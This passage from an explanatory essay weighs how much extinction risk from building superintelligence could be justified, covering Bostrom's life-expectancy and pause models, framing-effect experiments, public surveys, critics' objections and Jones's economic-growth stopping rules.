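The choice between the two comparisons depends on which baseline humanity faces. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that everyone now alive will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

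The two slogans use "everyone dies" in different senses. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that all people die together and nobody comes after them. Bostrom means that people die one at a time, as they always have, while their children live on. The two may be nearly the same for an individual, but only the first would end the species. No known threat is certain to wipe out humanity if superintelligence is never built, although Bostrom adds that some risk of extinction would remain, and he expects it to grow.

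Bostrom states that his paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts the loss of future generations, for later work. On the person-affecting view, the surgery comparison is reasonable, and his calculation from years of life gives a very high threshold for acceptable risk. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival will find Russian roulette the more accurate comparison, even if the prize for surviving is large.

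Other objections to the surgery comparison don't depend on future generations. A surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed to it, while the builders of a superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people at once, including healthy children with most of a lifetime ahead of them, whose baseline looks much more like the roulette player's. A surgeon can also quote a death rate from earlier operations, but nobody has built a superintelligence before. Finally, without superintelligence, researchers would still develop treatments with the help of weaker AI systems, and every year of life those treatments added would lower the risk worth taking.

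The surgery comparison does improve on roulette in one way, because it allows for waiting. A roulette player gains nothing by waiting, since the gun will be just as dangerous tomorrow, but a patient can ask whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom spends much of his paper on the equivalent question about AI.

### Experiments with the same facts in different words

The facts of roulette and surgery differ, so a person can sensibly accept one and refuse the other. Psychologists have also found that people's answers change when only the wording changes.

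In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain programme. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* includes the original wording.

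The other group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Saving 200 of the 600 people is the same result as losing 400, yet this time 78% chose the gamble. People tended to avoid risk when they thought about lives saved and to seek it when they thought about lives lost.

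The effect has held up well. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, hundreds of papers have reported it. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries, 66% of participants chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about deaths. The gap was about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original experiment.

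If the same pattern held for AI, people would be more willing to gamble after reading that 170,000 people will die every day without a cure for ageing than after reading how many will live full and healthy lives without one. Both descriptions could be accurate. The disease experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because their worst outcome was 600 deaths and their odds were the same in every version. But they give a questioner good reason to try both descriptions, and to distrust any answer that changes from one to the other.

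The way a question describes the future also affects the answer. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people in each sample ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who devised the puzzle, thought the second step was far worse, because survivors could rebuild and extinction would destroy the whole human future.

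Most people disagreed with Parfit when they read the plain version. The researchers then tried other wordings on separate groups. One group read about zebras instead of humans, and another about a catastrophe that left people sterile instead of killing them. A third read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth read that any survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way, without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of each group that thought the last step, to extinction, was worse.

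| Wording | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The utopian wording shifted people towards Parfit's view by a similar amount in the British sample of 1,251 people and the American sample of 855. In a small group who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 86% agreed with Parfit even with the plain wording.

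The researchers asked how bad extinction is, and didn't ask what risk anyone would accept. Their results are still relevant to the utopia button. In the experiment, humanity reached utopia simply by surviving, so extinction took it away, whereas with the button people reach utopia only by taking the risk. A promise of utopia could therefore raise someone's threshold if the machine is the only way to get there, or lower it if humanity would get there anyway and the machine could ruin everything. A questioner who mentions utopia needs to explain whether refusal only delays it.

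The wording also determines which option counts as acting. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an act more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In the usual AI question, building is the act, so a person with this bias will blame the builder for a 10% risk of extinction but blame nobody for deaths from diseases that the AI would have cured.

Reversing the default is a simple check. Suppose the machine will start by itself at midnight, with the same odds and benefits, unless someone presses a button to stop it for good. Anyone who would neither start the machine nor stop it is responding to more than the outcomes. Many philosophers believe that killing is worse than letting die, and a person who agrees has a principled reason to treat the two buttons differently. But then their refusal to build isn't evidence that they think a 10% risk outweighs the benefits.

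### What surveys have asked

We lack good surveys of how much extinction risk from AI the public or AI researchers would accept. Pollsters have mostly asked about other things, such as concern and the pace of development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Concern doesn't show how much risk people would accept, because someone can be very worried about a 10% risk and still think it worth taking, or be calm about AI because they believe the risk is close to zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports researchers' estimates of the danger, not the level of risk they would accept.

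The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. It contrasts this with expert assessments of AI risk that are at least 4,000 times higher, a ratio the university calculated and no respondent chose. The 94% figure doesn't establish a threshold of one in 30 million for extinction, because respondents may have been thinking of a medical chatbot or a driverless car, and they may not have known the figure for flying.

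*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked people how high the probability of extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China.

In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first roughly halved the median figure for extinction, which was 9.5% in this group and 20% among those who went straight to the extinction question.

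Despite the lower number, the two groups wanted governments to give extinction risks almost the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues. In the earlier American sample, about 63% of the 185 participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% said the likelihood of extinction would have to be higher than they estimated to justify that. At least a third must therefore have contradicted themselves. A percentage that someone produces on the spot in a survey may not reflect a settled view.

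These answers also address a different question from the one about the machine, because they concern spending money to reduce an existing danger, not adding to it. A person might say that extinction should become the top priority once its risk reaches 20%, since governments have other urgent work, and still refuse to let a company create a new 1% risk.

One informal online poll asked directly at what probability of doom it becomes unacceptable to develop human-level AI. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people answered, and one of them set the limit at 80%. They were self-selected readers of a forum where AI risk is a regular topic. They probably weren't all answering the same question either, because the poll let people decide what counted as doom. Of the 21 people who answered the part about what counted, about four in five did not include a world in which AI had taken control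 from humans but left them alive.

A survey that could support firmer conclusions would give everyone the same definition of doom and the same time period. It would randomly vary the baseline, so that some people read about a world with steadily improving medicine and others about one with a serious risk of nuclear war. It would ask people separately how large they think the real risk is and how large a risk they would accept, and it would let them choose to wait.

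## A threshold computed from years of life

Bostrom backs his comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery with a calculation. In the February 2026 paper, he works out how high the risk of killing everyone would have to be before launching superintelligence lowered the average life expectancy of people now alive.

The calculation is based on the person-affecting view that people who never come into existence have lost nothing. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they might have had. By the same reasoning, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse. Someone can hold this view without being selfish, because they can care as much about a stranger's death as about their own.

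Bostrom also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral claims of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, so the calculation is fairly simple.

### Forty years or 1,400

The first version compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that could give everyone the health of a 20-year-old and keep them that way. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400 years.

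Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even at a 97% risk of extinction, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching is better if

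*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's chance of dying in a given year without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If the chance of death is the same every year, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*₀ of 2.5% and 1,400 years to an *m*₁ of about 0.07%. The formula is the expected-value threshold, 1 − *B*/*V*, with the baseline and the benefit measured in quality-adjusted years of life.

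| Years left if the launch succeeds | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the bottom row, superintelligence improves medicine but does not stop ageing, so people gain only 20 years. The limit then drops to one third, still far above 10%. By this arithmetic, a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone would be worth launching if success raised the average remaining life from 40 years to about 44.5. This result does not depend on the 1,400-year figure, so anyone who finds it absurd has to object to another part of the argument.

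Bostrom calls his figure conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. When a LessWrong reader complained that the figure looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was, and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can go up even when the risk is high. The exact figure makes little difference, since 400 years would give a limit of 90%.

### Discounting, quality and attitudes to risk

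The simple model values a year of life in the year 3000 as highly as next year. Many people don't, so Bostrom applies a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 40 expected years shrink to the equivalent of about 18, and the 1,400 years to about 33. The longer span shrinks much more because most of its years are far in the future, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

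If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would go back up to 72%. If the improvement is large enough, discounting can even become a reason to hurry, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life.

The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubled their remaining years and tails killed them on the spot, even with a small bonus for heads. To allow for this, he values a life of *x* years (discounted and adjusted for quality) at

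*x*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ)

γ measures how quickly extra years lose their value as a person has more of them. If γ is zero, every year counts the same. Bostrom's main figure is 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling the length of a life then makes it only about 67% more valuable. Combined with the 3% discount and the doubled quality of life, this value of γ lowers the limit to 61%.

A γ of 0.26 represents quite mild caution. Leaving discounting aside, a person with 40 years left and that γ would refuse the toss for 80 years but accept it for 103. Many people would refuse it for 103 years too, and perhaps for any number of years. If γ were 0.9, with everything else unchanged, the limit would be 12%. Health economists estimated γ from ordinary lifespans, so it is unclear whether the same number describes how people feel about living for centuries.

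### When waiting is possible

Bostrom's next model lets humanity delay the launch. Each year of delay gives safety research time to make the launch less dangerous, but some people die that year who might otherwise have lived for centuries.

An approximate rule follows from comparing the gain and the loss from one more year. Let *p* be the present risk and *k* the fraction of it that research removes each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by *k* × *p*. During that year a fraction *m*₀ of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *k* × *p* is greater than *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), and the time to launch comes when

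*p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*₀/*k*

With *m*₀ at 2.5% and *k* at 10%, the right-hand side is 0.25, so *p* is 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points. The loss from waiting is only 1.25 points, because 2.5% of people lose a one-in-two chance. At 20%, the gain and the loss are both two points. The risk takes about nine years to fall from 50% to 20%, so that is the best wait.

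This rule ignores the ordinary years people enjoy while they wait, which are worth little next to 1,400. Bostrom's exact formula includes them and puts the launch threshold at (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), where *k* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 19%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to reach it. The table combines these limits with Bostrom's waiting times.

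| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rapid progress makes for short waits because the work is soon finished. Very slow progress often makes for no wait at all, since people would die in large numbers for a small gain in safety. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth having. (For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's table has a wait of 14.3 years. A LessWrong reader who recomputed it found that the formula gives 31.4.)

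By the formula, it is best to launch a machine with a 10% risk immediately unless research removes at least a fifth of the risk each year. If research could halve the risk every year, it would be best to wait about a year and a half and launch when the risk had fallen to 3.4%. This is well below the 97% risk that would be acceptable if the choice were now or never, although the people, the benefits and the values are the same in both cases.

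When people can wait, the size of the prize barely affects the limit, because a larger prize makes launching soon and launching safely more important to the same extent. In the now-or-never choice, a larger prize pushes the limit towards 100%. With waiting allowed, if success brought a million years instead of 1,400, the limit at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. A million years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case, as the LessWrong reader who thought the 1,400 arbitrary suspected, but only if waiting were impossible or added very little safety.

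The other adjustments also matter less when people can wait. The next table adds them one at a time. The waits again come from Bostrom, for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Limit if the choice is now or never | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life alone | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 11.3 years |
| With life after success also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
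| With γ also at 0.26 | 61% | 8.4 years |

The death rate has a much bigger effect, and Bostrom's choice of it overstates how many people would die during a wait of a few years. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it has people dying too soon, since most people alive today will die several decades from now. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for people growing older during the wait, the rule's limit falls from 20% to 9%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from nine years to about 17.

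A planner using the model would eventually launch, as long as research keeps making progress. One LessWrong reader worried that the planner might find a three-year wait optimal this year and another three-year wait optimal next year, but after a year of progress the risk is lower, so the remaining wait is a year shorter. Bostrom does discuss a human version of the problem, in which people postpone a frightening decision each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

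### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level abilities in every area, and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

The advice depends on when safety research is most productive. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available, and risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

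If the risk starts at 20% in this scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is how long the two productive periods last. By then the risk is down to about 10%, and reducing it by a further 5% a year wouldn't justify the deaths during a longer pause. A starting risk of 50% gives the same pause. At 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years, ending when progress slows to 2%. The first two pauses are short because Bostrom assumed the rapid progress would last only 1.3 years. If researchers needed five years with the real system to make the same progress, the best pause would be longer.

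The same reasoning explains the hurry before AGI arrives. As many people die during a year spent waiting for AGI as during a year's pause after it arrives, but the year of waiting reduces the risk less. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, with risk falling by 5% a year until then. If someone could bring it forward to today, and the starting risk were 20% or 50%, it would be best to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At a starting risk of 80%, it would be better to launch about two years later than the normal date.

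Bostrom's proposal to develop AI quickly and pause later is safe only if developers can pause. He admits that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses he recommends. A developer that speeds up and then cannot pause loses the early years of safety research and gains nothing in return. Bostrom also warns that a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, computing power could accumulate and make later progress more sudden, or a temporary ban might become permanent. One critic replied that several of these harms come from a pause that fails to stop development, and so do not count against one that works. That is fair, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely the pause is to work.

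### The same rule for the survival of humanity

Bostrom cites an earlier, simpler model of this kind, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Binder published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. Binder aimed to maximize the chance that humanity survives and achieves its potential, regardless of who is alive to see it. In this model, the risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first.

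The mathematics is almost identical. Let *d* be the annual risk of extinction from other causes. The probability of surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch is highest when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *d*/*k*

This rule replaces the death rate in the earlier rule with an extinction rate, which matters because humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the limit is about 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, humanity should wait about 39 years, compared with nine under the person-affecting rule.

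At risks between 1% and 20%, an actor concerned with the people alive now would launch, while one concerned with the survival of humanity would wait. Binder saw this gap as dangerous because a government afraid of losing a war would also accept a higher risk than is best for humanity. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 30% to 15%, such a government might launch when it would otherwise have waited, which would make a catastrophe more likely.

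Binder's model also implies, awkwardly, that even a very dangerous launch is worthwhile if research can't make it safer and the risk from other causes never goes away, because humanity would then be certain to die out eventually. This conclusion assumes that nothing except the launch would ever reduce those other risks. The reasoning is the same as in the surgery comparison, but applied to the species.

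### What people want besides more years

Häggström, who had argued from the taxi case that AI developers need the public's permission, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects first to its exclusive focus on people alive today. Bostrom had spent much of his career arguing for the importance of future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which takes the opposite side from Häggström, traces the case for treating extinction as a special kind of harm to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

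Häggström's second complaint concerns people's actual preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he expects they would find the question absurd. A defender could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström thinks imposing such a gamble on them for their own good would be unacceptable paternalism.

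Bostrom answered criticisms similar to Häggström's on LessWrong, though he did not publish a direct reply to Häggström in these exchanges. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote there that a count of life-years omits much of what people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom had covered children in the paper. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. On understanding the world, he replied that most people already don't understand the devices they use, and that AI could explain things better.

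His reply about the end of the world was less convincing. He said that the wish for humanity to continue belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for later work. But people alive today have this wish, and a person-affecting view can count it without giving any weight to people who will never exist. A parent who wants humanity to continue loses something if it doesn't, just as they would if their own plans failed.

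Another reader tested how much this would matter by reprogramming Bostrom's waiting model, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%, for an average of 1,120 more years of life. People who gave up a tenth of those years would still average 1,008 and could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every launch in Bostrom's basic table would come at least 28 years from now.

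This is more damaging than rejecting the person-affecting view outright, because it uses Bostrom's own equations. If success brings 1,400 years of life, people can wait 11 years and still expect to live for a thousand, so even modest concern for humanity's future outweighs the case for hurrying. Roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die during that wait at the model's death rate, and perhaps a tenth at the real one. Even so, a person who accepts the model's account of their own interests may want to launch much later than the model's recommended date.

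Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, rejected Bostrom's starting point. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also imagined a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Nothing would be wrong with that world under the version of the person-affecting view that Bostrom uses, but Habryka was confident that practically any elected politician would call it a catastrophe.

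Bostrom answered that he was not defending the view as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, like a party in a "moral parliament" where several theories share the decision, and that it is useful to know how that party would vote. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people as equals. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger, because even a limited concern for the future can make a large difference in the reprogrammed model.

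### Did Bostrom call 97% acceptable?

Bostrom's main definition of *x* is the chance that everyone dies, but he notes in a footnote that it could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One LessWrong critic applied the second definition to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, the same as for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so both launches are acceptable under the simple model. The critic thought nearly everyone would find the certain version monstrous. Yet it is better than the gamble in one respect, because it is sure to leave 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

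Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, given its assumptions. It leaves out risk aversion and how gains and losses are spread among people, so he built more complicated models. He also thought that deliberately killing a random group of people might differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The certain launch would produce a terrible inequality between the survivors and the dead, while the gamble gives everyone the same outcome.

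He is right about what the model can establish. The risk at which average lifespan starts to fall may not be the risk at which a decent government should refuse. But the paper's wording makes it easy for people quoting the figure to confuse the two. Bostrom titled the table containing the 97% figure "Acceptable AI-risk", and wrote in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

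Häggström and Kulveit both suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The bold claim here would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying would lengthen the average life, setting all other considerations aside. In Bostrom's defence, the paper's subtitle restricts it to "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and he writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. But in the conclusion he says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a politician who read only that page could easily take it as advice to press on.

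Häggström also faults the paper for not mentioning consent. He would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the options can help whoever decides. The two positions are compatible, because even a perfect calculation of life expectancy would not settle who had the right to act on it.

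Several readers also objected that some outcomes could be worse than extinction. If a launch could leave people in permanent servitude to an AI or its owners, some failures should count as less than zero, and the limit should be lower. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that an AI that escapes human control might not kill everybody. The chance of losing control is therefore not the same as *x*, and people could accept a higher chance of losing control if survivors still had lives worth living.

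### Whether success would bring rejuvenation

All the high limits assume that a successful launch is followed at once by medicine that restores youth. No such medicine exists. The 1,400-year figure also assumes that the medicine works for everyone and keeps working for centuries.

Bostrom himself writes that AI systems slightly weaker than AGI probably wouldn't reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. A superintelligence might design better drugs and run better trials, but it would still have to find out whether a treatment stayed safe over decades, and somebody would have to manufacture billions of doses.

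A delay alone lowers the limit only slightly. If rejuvenation arrived ten years after the launch and people continued to die at 2.5% a year until then, the average life after success would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100, and the limit from 97% to 96%. Unequal access matters more. If only one person in a hundred received the treatment, the average would be about 54 years and the limit about 25%. A LessWrong reader raised the possibility that only billionaires would benefit, in which case the average would hardly rise.

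The most important assumption is that people have no other route to a very long life. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years, since most of them could still expect to be alive. He also models a world in which the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause once AGI is available then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if future years are discounted at 1.5% instead of 3%.

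A critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied to another reader that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, and that expensive treatments would take time to make a difference worldwide. He acknowledged that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, and saw that as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

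The omission greatly changes the now-or-never limit. Suppose scientists working with weaker AI would achieve full rejuvenation in 20 years. At the model's death rate, people alive today could then expect to live about 865 more years without any superintelligence. If a superintelligence would achieve rejuvenation in ten years, launching it would be worth a risk of up to 21%. If it would take 15 years, the limit would be 11%, barely enough to justify building the 10% machine. If the superintelligence would take ten years but the scientists had only an even chance of succeeding on their own, the limit would be 59%.

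## A threshold computed from economic growth

Economists who ask how much risk AI would justify have usually started with income rather than length of life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but may kill everyone. Jones later named this the Oppenheimer Question in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), and asked his audience what risk they would take, giving 1% and 10% as examples.

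The American economy has grown by about 2% per person a year for the past 150 years. Jones chose a growth rate of 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, incomes double about every seven years and reach 55 times their present level after 40 years.

### What extra income is worth

A rise in income from $20,000 to $40,000 changes a person's life far more than a rise from $1,020,000 to $1,040,000. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for how well off someone is at each level of yearly spending, or consumption. In Jones's functions, γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Bostrom used the same symbol for how quickly the value of extra years of life falls.

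If *c* is consumption, with the present American average set at 1, the three versions that Jones compares are

- 6 + log *c* when γ is 1 (log utility)
- 7 − 1/*c* when γ is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) when γ is 3

With log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so utility approaches 7 but never exceeds it. Economists call such a function bounded. Even infinite wealth would raise utility only from 6 to 7, because extra consumption, such as a fourth television, adds very little once people are rich.

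The formulas count death as zero, and the 6, 7 and 6.5 in them set how much better than death an ordinary life is. Jones derives these numbers from the value of a year of life. A typical American estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

### When to switch the machine off

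In the simpler of Jones's two models, the only decision is how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises income at a rate *g*, here 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, the chance of survival is e⁻ᵟᵀ, and income is eᵍᵀ times its starting level and stays there permanently. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

Suppose people consider one more year. They take a chance δ of losing everything, which costs them δ × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is their utility. They gain an extra *g* × *c* of income, worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit. They should carry on while the gain is larger, and stop when

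δ × *u*(*c*) = *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*)

Dividing both sides by δ × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the stopping rule

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v*(*c*), which equals *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For Americans today it is 6. At an annual risk of 1%, a year of AI costs 1% of something worth six times consumption, or 6% of consumption, and brings 10%, so it is worth having. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with extra income, and they should stop once *v* reaches 10.

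| γ | Years to run the AI at a 1% annual risk | Final income (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The rows differ because *v* rises with income at different rates. With log utility, *v* is 6 + log *c*, so income has to rise 55-fold to take *v* from 6 to 10. With γ at 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, and a 57% rise in income is enough. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's institute for economic policy (SIEPR), Jones said the one-in-three gamble was the surprising part.

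At an annual risk of 2%, people with any of these values should switch the AI off immediately. The risk from running it for a year is then as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is still only 10%. The drop from 40 years to none looks abrupt because Jones tabulates only two levels of risk. The first year breaks even at an annual risk of 10% divided by 6, or about 1.67%, and the best running time grows steadily as the risk falls below that. With log utility, it is 2.5 years at an annual risk of 1.6%, 20 years at 1.25% and 40 years at 1%.

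Log utility also implies, oddly, that people should accept more total risk from the machine when its annual risk is lower. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the best choice is to run it for 140 years, which carries a 50% chance of extinction and leaves any survivors with more than a million times today's income. When γ is 2, the total risk people should accept never rises above about 5.4%, whatever the annual risk. This makes γ = 2 much easier to use as a guide, since nobody knows the annual risk, and Jones says his own figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up".

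A recent policy proposal allows far more risk than either. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping each frontier company's existential risk at, for example, 1% a month. That is a rate of about 12% a year, and by Jones's rule the risk would be worth taking only if growth exceeded 72% a year. However, the cap is partly a concession to the danger of falling behind a rival, which Jones's model doesn't include.

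### Infinite income and a one-in-seven risk

The 10% machine from the start of the debate carries a one-off risk, so the stopping rule does not apply to it directly. But Jones's utility functions do. Suppose γ is 2, and the machine would raise everyone's income to infinity at once. Success is worth 7 and the baseline is worth 6. Building is better if

(1 − *p*) × 7 > 6

which is true when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. The table gives the same calculation for more modest machines.

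| Income after success | Highest one-off risk, log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

By these figures, a 10% risk of extinction is worth taking if income rises to a little less than double its current level with log utility, or to triple if γ is 2. If γ is 3, no increase in income is large enough to justify the risk.

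The 14% is much higher than the 4% in the stopping table, although γ is 2 in both. This is partly because the prize is bigger, and partly because a one-off machine must be accepted or rejected as a whole, while people who can stop will do so once another year isn't worth its own risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, they do best by stopping after 4.5 years, which raises expected utility from 6 to about 6.08. If they carried on, they would gradually lose this gain, and after about ten years, at a total risk of 9.5%, they would be no better off than if they had never started. The question "what risk would you accept?" could therefore refer to the total risk at which it is best to stop (4%) or the total risk beyond which the run is worse than never starting (9.5%).

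### What halving the death rate does

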